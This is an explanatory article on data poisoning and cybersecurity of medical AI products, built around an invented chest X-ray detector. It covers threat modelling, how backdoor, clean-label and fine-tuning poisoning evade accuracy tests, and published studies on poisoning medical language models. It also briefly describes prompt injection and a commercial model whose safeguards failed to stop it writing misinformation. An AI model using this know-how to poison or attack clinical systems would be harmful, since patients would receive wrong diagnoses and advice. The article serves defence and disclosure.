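# Data poisoning and cybersecurity of medical AI products, and what manufacturers should disclose about resilience

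## What a medical AI product consists of and where it can be attacked

A medical AI product is a medical device, often software alone, that relies on a machine-learning model. The model is a program whose output depends on numbers fitted to past examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. These products mark suspicious areas on scans, suggest insulin doses, classify heart rhythms and, more recently, draft clinical text. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 of them by December 2024, and that 76.5% were for radiology.

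Medical AI products need the same protection as any networked device, and so do their training data and learned parameters. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts altered examples into the training data, which can change how the product affects patients without any change to its code. Attackers can also manipulate the images or text the product receives in use, or query the model repeatedly to copy it or learn about the patients whose records trained it. Hospitals can rarely test for these attacks on their own, so they depend on what the manufacturer discloses.

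### An invented product, from the X-ray room to retraining

This section uses an invented product with invented figures as its example. The product flags suspected collapsed lung (pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays, so that a radiologist reads those images first. It then drafts a sentence for the radiology report. The manufacturer built the detector itself and bought a language model from another company to draft the sentence. While drafting, the language model searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, for hospital guidelines. The manufacturer trained the detector on 200,000 images of 60,000 patients from 12 hospitals, and retrains it every six months.

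Data collection begins when a radiographer takes an X-ray. The hospital's imaging archive stores the image, and an analyst or research coordinator exports a batch to the manufacturer. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, consider these staff, who handle images as part of their work, the most likely poisoners. They note that such a person can add or alter data within their own job but cannot access the model's code, the training servers or the installed product. Twelve hospitals have at least twelve such groups of staff. If the hospitals contributed equally, each supplied about 16,700 images.

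The next step is labelling, which attaches the correct answer to each image. The labels may come from radiologists, a contractor's annotators, or a program that extracts them from existing radiology reports. Any of these can change a label from "collapsed lung" to "normal" without altering the image.

Training happens on the manufacturer's computers or on rented ones, so its engineers and the cloud provider's administrators have access. So, less visibly, do the people who wrote the software libraries and any ready-made model that the engineers started from. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy techniques, lists libraries, pre-trained weights and build files as the entry points of a "supply-chain adversary". (Weights are the fitted numbers that make up a model.)

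Engineers test the model on images they held back from training. These usually come from the same hospitals as the training images, so a poisoner may have supplied part of both sets. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Even a clean test set will miss a backdoor if none of its images contain the trigger.

At release, the manufacturer packages the tested model and sends it to hospitals through an update server. Release engineers and anyone who holds the company's software signing keys have access at this stage. Once a hospital installs the package, many more people have access. Images reach the detector through the X-ray machine, the network and the archive, each with its own administrators and weaknesses. Hospital staff edit the guidelines in the retrieval store. Every user with a login can send the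 product images and read its answers.

Retraining connects the end of this chain to its beginning. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) divide an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment, and assume that data from operation flow back into training. If the collapsed-lung product works this way, a technician at a hospital that bought it can contribute data to the next version. In one scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider with access to the imaging archive places altered images among those that a hospital routinely collects for retraining a pneumonia detector. They built the scenario from laboratory results and knowledge of hospital workflows, and state that it does not describe a real incident.

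### The classes of attack

The vocabulary comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by when they happen and what the attacker controls.

Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's weights directly. Model poisoning is a concern mainly with models bought from third parties and with federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model by exchanging model updates without sharing their records.

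Input attacks change what a model receives in use without changing the model itself. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model misreads it, and using one is also called evasion. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow instructions hidden in the material they read. Backdoor attacks involve both training and use. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the inputs in use, but this seems too strict for medicine. Abtahi and colleagues point out that a trigger can coincide with a characteristic some patients already have, in which case the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training.

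Model theft includes copying the model file and model extraction, which means building a copy from the model's answers to many queries. The fourth class is leakage of patient data. An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, or model inversion to reconstruct features of those data. Some of these attacks need only query access, which every customer has. Kiribuchi and colleagues divide attacks into eleven types. One of these, inputs designed to use up so much computation that the product slows or stalls, does not fit fully into any of the four classes.

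### Why the software can be intact and the model compromised

Most people picture a hospital cyberattack as ransomware. A gang breaks into the network, encrypts the files and demands money for the key. Staff notice the same day because their systems stop working. The repair can be painful but is familiar. The hospital shuts the intruder out and restores the files from backups.

Data poisoning differs from a conventional cyberattack in nearly every respect. It does not require a break-in, since the poisoner may be an employee making a permitted export. The product keeps working, and the code that feeds an X-ray through the detector is exactly what the engineers wrote. Only the weights have changed, and the manufacturer's own training run changed them. A virus scanner therefore finds no malicious code, and the digital signature is valid because it proves only that the file is the one the manufacturer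 released. Abtahi and colleagues write that the corruption is in what the model has learned, and that its wrong answers look like any other answers. Engineers have no faulty line of code to patch, and restoring a backup brings back the poisoned model if the poisoning is older than the backup.

More fundamentally, Vassilev and colleagues point out that much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions, while no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences for these algorithms have been adopted because they appear to work. A manufacturer can therefore report how its model performed against the attacks it tried, but can seldom promise more than that.

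Ordinary security remains just as important, because the two kinds of attack combine. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) modelled a hospital assistant built around a language model and described each attack as a path from what must already have gone wrong, through what the attacker then does, to the resulting harm. For example, a stolen password might be followed by a prompt injection. In their model, the many threats merged into a few dominant paths through shared choke points, which is good news for defenders. However, this result came from analysis, not from attacking a working hospital system.

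### Building the threat model

A threat model is a written list of what could be attacked, by whom, how, and with what harm to patients. The FDA-funded *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (MITRE and MDIC, 2021) organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, how that could fail or be attacked, how the team will respond to each threat, and whether it has done all this well enough. According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the FDA recommends that the threat model for an AI device include AI risks such as poisoning, evasion and model stealing.

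Tracing the collapsed-lung product from the X-ray room to retraining already answers the first question. The next step is to list each thing worth attacking (the asset), how someone could reach it, and who is in a position to do so. The harm should be described in clinical terms, such as "missed collapsed lung", because "loss of integrity" means nothing to a radiologist. The last column, which people tend to leave out, is how anyone would notice.

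| Asset | Route | Who could do it | Harm to patients | How it would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images and labels | Altered images or labels in a routine export | Staff at any of the 12 hospitals; labelling contractor | Missed collapsed lungs at every hospital using that version | Tests on images from hospitals that supplied no training data; otherwise a cluster of missed cases |
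| Cases collected for retraining | Altered images or false corrections in the archive | Anyone who can write to a contributing hospital's archive | The same, from the next version on | Old and new versions disagree on the same images |
| Detector weights and update package | Replacement on the build or update server | Intruder; employee; supplier of a software library | Wrong results at all hospitals at once | Signature check, unless the swap came before signing |
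| X-ray image on its way to the detector | Alteration in the machine, network or archive | Intruder; anyone controlling connected equipment | A missed collapse, or a needless chest drain | Radiologist sees that flag and image disagree |
| Bought-in language model | Tampering at the seller, or an unannounced change | Seller's staff; intruder at the seller | Draft sentence omits or misstates the finding | Fixed test cases, rerun after every change |
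| Guidelines in the retrieval store | False guideline, or instructions hidden in a document | Staff with editing rights; author of an imported document | Draft recommends the wrong follow-up | Log of edits that a named person reviews |
| The detector as a thing to copy | Many queries, with the answers recorded | Customer; thief of a login | None directly; a copy helps in preparing altered images | Unusual volume or pattern of queries |
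| Records of the 60,000 patients | Queries or analysis of the weights | Customer; anyone who obtains the file | Exposure of a diagnosis or hospital stay | Probably not at all, so the manufacturer must test before release |

Software can help fill in such a list. *SAMD* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to identify the technologies in a device, look up their known vulnerabilities and write scenarios for feeding the device false data. On five FDA-cleared AI devices, it identified technologies with 100% precision, but on average only 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved applied to those technologies. The 95.3% accuracy reported for its attack scenarios is a language model's judgement. Such a tool produces a reasonable first draft, but someone who knows the product still has to remove the vulnerabilities that don't apply and add any that are missing.

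### Ranking the rows

The eight rows need to be ranked by how many patients would be harmed and how badly, and by how easy the attack is. To score ease, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws that considers where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a user has to do something. They had to make their own assumptions where no published flaw resembled an attack on a language model, so the order of the rows is useful but the decimals in the scores are not very reliable.

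For the collapsed-lung product, poisoned retraining cases probably rank first. They could make the product miss an emergency, the next update would spread the fault to every hospital, and many people have the access needed to carry out the attack. A poisoner may need to alter only a few hundred images. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery commonly takes 6 to 12 months, a figure they describe as expert judgement. In that time, the manufacturer would retrain once or twice more on the same images.

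The retrieval store is even easier to attack, since editing a document takes no technical skill, but a radiologist reads the resulting sentence before signing the report, which makes the harm smaller, though not negligible on a busy night. Tampering with the purchased language model is hard for an outsider but would have very wide effects. Abtahi and colleagues suppose that one poisoned vendor model could reach 50 to 200 institutions. Ranking attacks by harm multiplied by ease would place a hard attack with terrible consequences next to an easy nuisance, so it is better to rate the two separately and require a written answer for every row where an attack could kill a patient, however unlikely.

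Model theft is more dangerous than such a ranking suggests, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test altered X-rays on their own computer for as long as they like. Weak protection against copying therefore makes altered-image attacks easier too.

How high altered images (the table's fourth row) rank among the attacks depends on the product. They would rank in the middle for a chest X-ray product when a radiologist also looks at each image, but at the top if the product cleared normal images unread. Mitra and colleagues regard false data injected while a product is in use as the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect, but their main example is blood-glucose management, where a phone app takes readings from other companies' meters and no clinician looks at each one.

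The playbook gives manufacturers four ways to respond to a ranked threat. They can eliminate it by removing the feature, for instance by not retraining on customers' images. They can also mitigate it with a safeguard, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as the hospital that controls who edits the guidelines. Accepting and transferring threats is legitimate and to some degree unavoidable, but MITRE and MDIC object to manufacturers doing either without saying so.

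### Lists that stop too early

The most common way manufacturers transfer security risk to hospitals without explaining it is to state that "this device must be installed on a secure network". MITRE and MDIC criticize this statement because it makes the hospital responsible for the whole problem without identifying the threats to defend against, and because a secure network is a poor assumption. According to *Threat Modeling for FDA Premarket Medical Device Submissions*, a guide by the security firm VerSprite, the FDA instead gives the example of assuming that the hospital network is hostile, with an adversary on it who can alter, drop and replay traffic.

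A list of attack points also needs to include the equipment that sends data to the device. Mitra and colleagues manually reviewed 15 AI devices, looking for known weaknesses in the cameras, meters, phones and archives that feed them, and judged 11 vulnerable to false data even if nobody compromised the device itself. One eye-disease detector took its images from a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. This was a paper review, and it does not show that anyone has exploited these weaknesses. Even a perfectly secure network would not prevent poisoning, because the altered images arrive over an approved, encrypted connection from a hospital that is supposed to send them.

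The other common gap is leaving out purchased models. The playbook's example of silent acceptance is a code library with a known flaw that nobody wrote down. A purchased language model fits the same description but is harder to inspect, because the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung product does not know what text its supplier trained on or who could alter it. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can also replace the model after the manufacturer has finished testing. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, promises guidance on tracking third-party AI and on an AI bill of materials, an inventory meant to make the parts of an AI product traceable, in *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025).

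Outsiders can't easily tell how often manufacturers do all this. Mitra and colleagues read the public device summaries and found that over 65% of those for AI devices described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. No summary from before 2014 mentioned an assessment. The summaries are short, and some of those manufacturers may well have a proper threat model in the confidential file, but a hospital has to ask for it.

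## How poisoned training data changes a clinical model

Poisoned retraining cases ranked first for the collapsed-lung product partly because a few hundred altered images might be enough to corrupt the detector. That looks like too few for a detector trained on 200,000 images, but whether it is depends on how training uses examples to set the model's weights.

### How training absorbs a false example

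During training, the detector reads an image and outputs a probability, p, that the lung has collapsed. The training program compares p with the label, y, which is 1 for "collapsed lung" and 0 for "normal". It then adjusts every weight slightly to bring p closer to y, and repeats this for each image, usually several times. The simplest detector multiplies each feature of the image by a weight and adds up the results. For this detector, the program lowers each weight by an amount proportional to (p − y) × x, where x is how strongly the feature appears in the image. If the amount is negative, the weight rises. Real detectors have many layers, but with the usual training objective, the program adjusts the weights in the last layer by the same rule.

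During training, an image that the detector already classifies correctly barely changes the model's weights, because the predicted probability p is close to the label y. A weight changes only when its feature is present in the image, because otherwise the feature's value x is zero.

Suppose an attacker relabels some collapsed lungs as normal. Similar training images then have contradictory labels, and the detector learns an output between them. If a share q of one kind of collapsed lung carries the wrong label, the output that best fits the data is p = 1 − q. With 5% of the labels wrong, the detector gives 0.95 and still flags the patient. To push p below a cut-off of 0.5, the attacker has to mislabel more than half of the images of that kind, so random relabelling is inefficient. Targeting a rare kind takes far fewer wrong labels. If the training set held only 300 images of small collapses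 in elderly women, and the detector could distinguish that group, 200 wrong labels would lower p to about 0.33 and the product would miss those patients.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images of collapsed lungs and labels them "normal". When the detector first trains on such an image, its output p may be 0.95 while the label y is 0, so the error p − y is 0.95. For a correctly labelled collapse with the same output, the error is −0.05. The poisoned image therefore moves the weights 19 times as far, and part of that movement changes the weight for the mark. Clean images don't contain the mark, so they don't move that weight back. After enough repetitions, the mark outweighs the visible signs of a collapsed lung.

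Unlike the previous two attacks, a clean-label attack leaves no contradiction between image and label for a radiologist to spot when checking a sample. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an attack whose poisoned data must pass a manual inspection of the labels. The attacker marks images of normal lungs and leaves their labels alone. The detector learns to associate the mark with "normal", and may then fail to flag a collapsed lung in a later patient whose image carries the mark. Each poisoned image has a weak effect because the detector already reads it correctly and p − y is small, so the attacker must use more images or distort them to make the lung itself harder to read. A second radiologist who rechecked every label, a sensible safeguard against wrong labels, would still pass every poisoned image.

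### Why accuracy on clean test data stays normal

Targeted poisoning barely lowers a model's overall accuracy, because accuracy is measured mostly on ordinary images, which the attack leaves almost unaffected. If small lung collapses in elderly women make up 15 of the 10,000 X-rays in a test set, missing all 15 lowers accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. For a detector with 95% accuracy, chance alone shifts the figure by about 0.2 points between test sets of that size. A backdoor can lower accuracy even less, because the test images don't contain its trigger.

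Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random wrong labels with backdoors. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, and again on 8,000 pictures of clothing, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures poisoned. Random wrong labels were visible in the ordinary accuracy scores. At 20%, one classifier's accuracy on the digits fell from 90.05% to 83.00%, although another, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than a point. Backdoors were much harder to see, because accuracy on clean pictures never fell by more than 1.15 points for digits or 3.3 points for clothing. The attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100% in every combination.

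These experiments used simple images and older classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about X-rays. But the difference between the two attacks follows from the training rule, and there is no obvious reason it would disappear in a hospital. A high accuracy figure in a disclosure rules out crude damage to the training data but little else.

### False articles in a language model's training text

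Language models learn from unlabeled text. For each text, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, a little better. A false article can therefore teach the model false information without a label or a trigger. The danger extends to clinical models because, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes, clinical researchers often build on shared pre-trained models.

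*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested how little false text it takes to poison a medical model. The researchers first sorted the parts of The Pile, a public collection that many language-model developers have used, by how easily a stranger could add text to them. They classed the PubMed collections of medical papers as stable, and copies of web pages, code repositories, forums and user-submitted subtitles as vulnerable. Most of the medical terms in The Pile occur in the PubMed parts, but the web pages contribute a significant number. The researchers also classed Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, although they concede that a well-timed edit could end up in a copy of the site.

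The false articles came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model whose safeguards failed to stop it from writing them. According to the supplement by Alber and colleagues, generating 50,000 articles of about 600 tokens each cost less than $100. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team produced 150,000 within 24 hours. The team then trained its own models from scratch. Seven had 1.3 billion weights, and six of those were poisoned. The training program swapped in false articles at random for 0.5% or 1% of the text, without changing The Pile itself. The team also trained models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens each.

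For the headline result, the team used a much smaller dose, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The sentence Futurism quotes from the paper doesn't make clear whether that means 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% more than a clean model produces, and anyone citing the figure in a risk file should check this first.

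To judge harm, the researchers gave poisoned and clean models the same sentence openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and manually reviewed hundreds of the completions. Several of the ten openings in the vaccine experiment pointed towards side effects and dangers. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same openings, but the harm rates are not estimates of how often the models would produce harmful text in everyday use.

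TechSpot quotes the team's finding that the corrupted models performed comparably to the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks were three sets of exam or research questions (MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA) and two medical parts of a general test called MMLU. All five are multiple choice, and the answer to which a model gives the highest probability is scored as its choice. The benchmarks probably did not detect the poisoning because few of their questions concerned the poisoned topics, and because picking an answer from a list is a different task from writing a paragraph about vaccine safety. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on example instructions and answers, did not repair the models, but checking their output against a database of medical facts flagged much of the misinformation.

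The study's supplement shows that the team poisoned only its own models, which were far smaller than anything a manufacturer would buy today. Later accounts have made the attack sound bigger. A summary from NYU Langone, whose researchers took part, reads as though the team had injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. The experiment shows that a tiny dose of misinformation has a measurable effect that exam scores don't reveal, but how much harm the same dose would cause in a commercial product is unknown.

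### Poisoned fine-tuning

Manufacturers rarely train a language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training briefly on their own examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin et al., 2025) examines what happens when those examples are poisoned.

Researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston, and had GPT-4 shorten them. For each note, they generated a normal and a harmful answer on three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes, with either the normal or the harmful answers, and tested them on the remaining 200. The table gives the share of test notes on which each model made the recommendation after clean and after poisoned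 fine-tuning.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Suggests a dangerous drug pair | Orders an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 28.4% → unclear |

The paper gives 7.06% for the last cell with a confidence interval of 82.09% to 91.04%, so 7.06% is almost certainly a misprint. Newer models did no better than older ones. The poisoned models also gave reasons for their advice. They recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell harmful answers from normal ones, it was right less than 1% of the time.

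Poisoned models scored only slightly lower on medical question sets. On MedQA, the GPT-4o version with poisoned vaccine answers scored 78.87%, and the clean version scored 81.93%. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being on the same level, which slightly understates the difference. On MedMCQA, the poisoned version scored 69.88% and the clean version 73.58%, a gap of more than three times its standard error. Buyers would not notice these gaps because they never have a clean version for comparison.

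The poisoned model gave bad advice on ordinary notes, without a rare trigger, so a test that counted vaccine recommendations would have caught it if the tester knew what rate to expect. That rate is hard to know because models differ even before fine-tuning, when GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for 8% of them. The design also assumes a strong attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning set and passes the finished model on to others. That description fits a dishonest supplier better than a technician who adds a few records to an export.

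Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of poisoning. Poisoned fine-tuning produced larger weights, and shrinking them cut the success of the X-ray attack on Llama-3.3 from 100% to 72%, with less effect on other tasks. Rewording the input at test time considerably weakened the attack on GPT-4o, but most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers also reworded the poisoned training examples.

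### Whether the number or the share matters

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a bigger training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

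The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by how improbable each output token was. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

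Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-weight model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference in that experiment.

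The way models are trained may help explain why adding clean data does little to dilute poisoned examples. Training processes the data in batches of fixed size, so each example adjusts the weights once per pass, however large the dataset. Adding clean examples adds steps to each pass without making the poisoned steps smaller. If the clean examples lack the trigger, they also do little to undo the poison's effect. This can't be the whole explanation, since Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the planted language switch. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some dilution.

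Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share rose, and some reached full strength only at about 75%. However, their training set stayed at 1,000 notes, so the number and share of poisoned notes rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects. Their clean examples also answered the same questions correctly and so counteracted the poison, as correctly labelled X-rays do when an attacker relabels others of the same kind. The share should therefore matter when clean data contradict the poison, and the number should matter when a trigger distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. This is an inference from the mechanism, and none of these studies tested it on medical images.

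Souly and colleagues used no images. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. For images, the main support comes from Abtahi and colleagues, who cite earlier studies in which image classifiers trained on 10,000 and on a million images both needed roughly 200 to 400 poisoned samples. Most of those studies used standard collections of everyday photographs.

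For the collapsed-lung product, 250 images are 0.125% of the training set and about 1.5% of the images from one of the 12 hospitals. A technician could add that many over a few months without changing anyone's workload. The evidence doesn't establish whether 250 is a threshold below which the product is safe, so it would be wrong to assure a regulator either way. It does justify dropping the common reassurance that a very large training set makes poisoning impractical.

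### Eight scenarios and the evidence under them

Abtahi and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply this research to health care. They reviewed 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and built eight hypothetical attacks from them. The table lists their assumptions and their own confidence rating for each.

| Target | What the attacker alters | Assumed amount | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
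|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Images in the archive | 250–300 of a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for treatment advice | Clinicians' feedback used for tuning | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | Not stated | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained by several hospitals | Model updates from one hospital | One of 20–50 hospitals | Over a year | Medium |
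| Software that writes up consultations | Scripted visits by fake patients | 200–500 people | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Past allocation records | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Past triage records | 300–500 | Over a year | Low |
| Purchased medical model | The vendor's training data | 1,000–2,000 samples | Over a year | Medium |

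Only the laboratory results behind these scenarios are measurements. In the experiments that Abtahi and colleagues collected, 100 to 500 poisoned samples usually gave attack success rates between 60% and 95%, depending on the type of model. Manufacturers should check the underlying study before quoting any of these ranges. For example, the row for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, the same range that Souly and colleagues covered, lists training sets of 1 to 100 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

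The entries in the last two columns are judgements. A "high" confidence rating requires direct support from health-care experiments, and none of the eight scenarios received it. "Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario. The detection times are estimates, because no one has measured how long it takes to discover a poisoned clinical product. Even so, the summary of findings lists 6 to 12 months beside the measured results, and another passage gives 6 to 24 months.

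The estimates do have some basis, however. Abtahi and colleagues cite a race adjustment that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until it was removed from a standard kidney function formula in 2022. The adjustment was not an attack, but it lasted that long even though the formula was public, so a hidden fault of the same kind could plausibly last longer than a year.

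### Poisoning by one hospital in federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, adds the average to the model and starts another round.

A hospital can poison this process through its records, as described above, or by altering the changes it sends back. With 12 equal hospitals, averaging shrinks each contribution to one twelfth, but this gives limited protection because the poisoned changes arrive again in every round. The honest hospitals' images don't contain the trigger, so their changes don't counteract the poisoning. A dishonest hospital could also enlarge its changes to offset the averaging. A server that rejects unusually large changes would stop this, but Abtahi and colleagues report that more careful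 attackers keep their changes within the normal range.

The cited experimental evidence is a simulation in which several participants fine-tuned a language model together and one of them was dishonest. Each participant held 10,000 examples, and with 250 poisoned samples the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. The medical scenario, in which one hospital makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers, extrapolates from such results to a different kind of model.

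The biggest change with federated learning is that poisoning becomes harder to investigate afterwards. If the collapsed-lung manufacturer suspects one hospital's export, it can inspect those 16,700 images. In federated learning, the images never leave the hospital, and the privacy measures may also hide each hospital's changes to the model from the server. The manufacturer would know that something was wrong with the shared model but not who had caused it. Protecting patients' privacy can therefore weaken the defence against poisoning, and a manufacturer that advertises its privacy protections should also say how it defends against poisoning.

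### Real incidents, and the case that ordinary attacks are easier

Researchers trained or tuned every poisoned model in the experiments above themselves, and none was used in patient care. Abtahi and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack as the real precedent for their vendor scenario. In that attack, intruders got into a software company's build process and reached thousands of organisations through its updates, but they tampered with code, not training data. The shortage of known cases is weak evidence either way, because a poisoned detector's misses look like ordinary misses, which hospitals rarely investigate as sabotage.

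Sceptics think attackers have better options than poisoning training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk for tools already in use that look up documents or act on their own. The results of Yang and colleagues lend this some support. They also attacked the models by adding malicious text to the instructions that a product silently sends with each question. This took no training and cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations to 6.5%, compared with 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting their material into the training set, so knowing that 250 documents are enough helps them less than it might seem. Criminals who want money can also turn to ransomware.

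For most products the sceptics are probably right about likelihood. If a manufacturer trained its model once, on images from known hospitals, and never retrains it on customers' data, stolen passwords deserve its attention first. But the argument about access comes from models trained on web text, where an attacker can plant a page but can't ensure that a developer collects it. A radiographer sends images to the collapsed-lung manufacturer as part of the job. Poisoning is also harder to undo than malicious instructions, which an engineer can read in a file and correct in an afternoon. Poisoned weights remain in use until someone works out what went wrong.

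Training data can also be corrupted without an attacker. If the program that extracts labels from old radiology reports misreads "no longer any sign of collapse" as a collapse, or makes the opposite mistake, it will mislabel every report with that wording. These are the same wrong labels an attacker would introduce, so a manufacturer has to find them even if it doubts it will ever be attacked.

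## Keeping poisoned data out and testing for what got in

A manufacturer can remove wrong labels and altered images most easily before training. After training, the manufacturer has to find them, retrain the detector and replace it at every hospital that uses it.

### Provenance records, hashes and caps

A provenance record states where each piece of data came from and who changed it. For an X-ray in the collapsed-lung product, it would name the hospital, the machine, the date, the person who exported the image and the source of the label. If the manufacturer later suspects one export, it can use the record to find those images and retrain without them, but the record does not stop anyone from sending a bad image. Abtahi and colleagues recommend provenance tracking as the main defence for past organ-allocation records and for purchased models, and point out that hospital archives often lack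 it. They base the recommendation on how the attacks work and do not measure how much tracking helps.

A cryptographic hash makes the record hard to falsify. The hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single pixel gives a different string. If the hospital computes the hash when it takes the X-ray and the manufacturer computes it again before training, a mismatch shows that the file changed in between. The hash should cover the label too, because an attacker can relabel an image without changing its pixels. The people who handle the images must not be able to edit the list of hashes, or an insider could replace an image and its hash together. Even then, matching hashes show only that the file hasn't changed since the hospital computed the first one, so they won't reveal whether a technician altered the image beforehand.

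Limiting how many images each person can add would slow that technician down. The cap should be a count, since the number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share when the attack uses a trigger. If the cap were, for example, 100 images per person per retraining round, an attacker who needs 250 would have to recruit two colleagues or keep going until the third round, a year after the first. This cap would not have worked for the original collection, because each hospital would have needed 167 people to export its 16,700 images. Caps also do little against groups. Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers could spread small additions over several institutions so that none of them looks unusual.

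### What a random audit can find

The simplest label check is to have a second radiologist reread a random sample. Suppose a training set of N images contains m poisoned ones and the manufacturer draws n images at random. Each poisoned image escapes the draw with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^m.

If 250 of the collapsed-lung product's 200,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.995^250) of including at least one of them. A sample of 2,400 has about a 95% chance.

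This helps only if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned image. A radiologist will probably notice a collapsed lung with the label "normal". Clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct, is much harder to see. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. If radiologists also caught only 14%, n/N in the formula would become 0.14 × n/N. The sample of 1,000 would then expose the poisoning about 16% of the time and the sample of 2,400 about 34%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 17,000 images.

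Provenance records greatly reduce the number of images to audit. If all 250 poisoned images came from one hospital and the manufacturer suspects that hospital, a random sample of 200 of its 16,700 images has the same 95% probability of including at least one. Auditing each retraining batch separately also reduces the work. If a batch of 10,000 new images contained 250 poisoned ones, a sample of about 120 would very likely include at least one.

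### Spectral signatures

Statistical methods can search all 200,000 images. They work on features, the numbers that a late layer of the detector calculates for each image before it gives its answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a search that runs as follows:

1. Train the detector on the possibly poisoned data.
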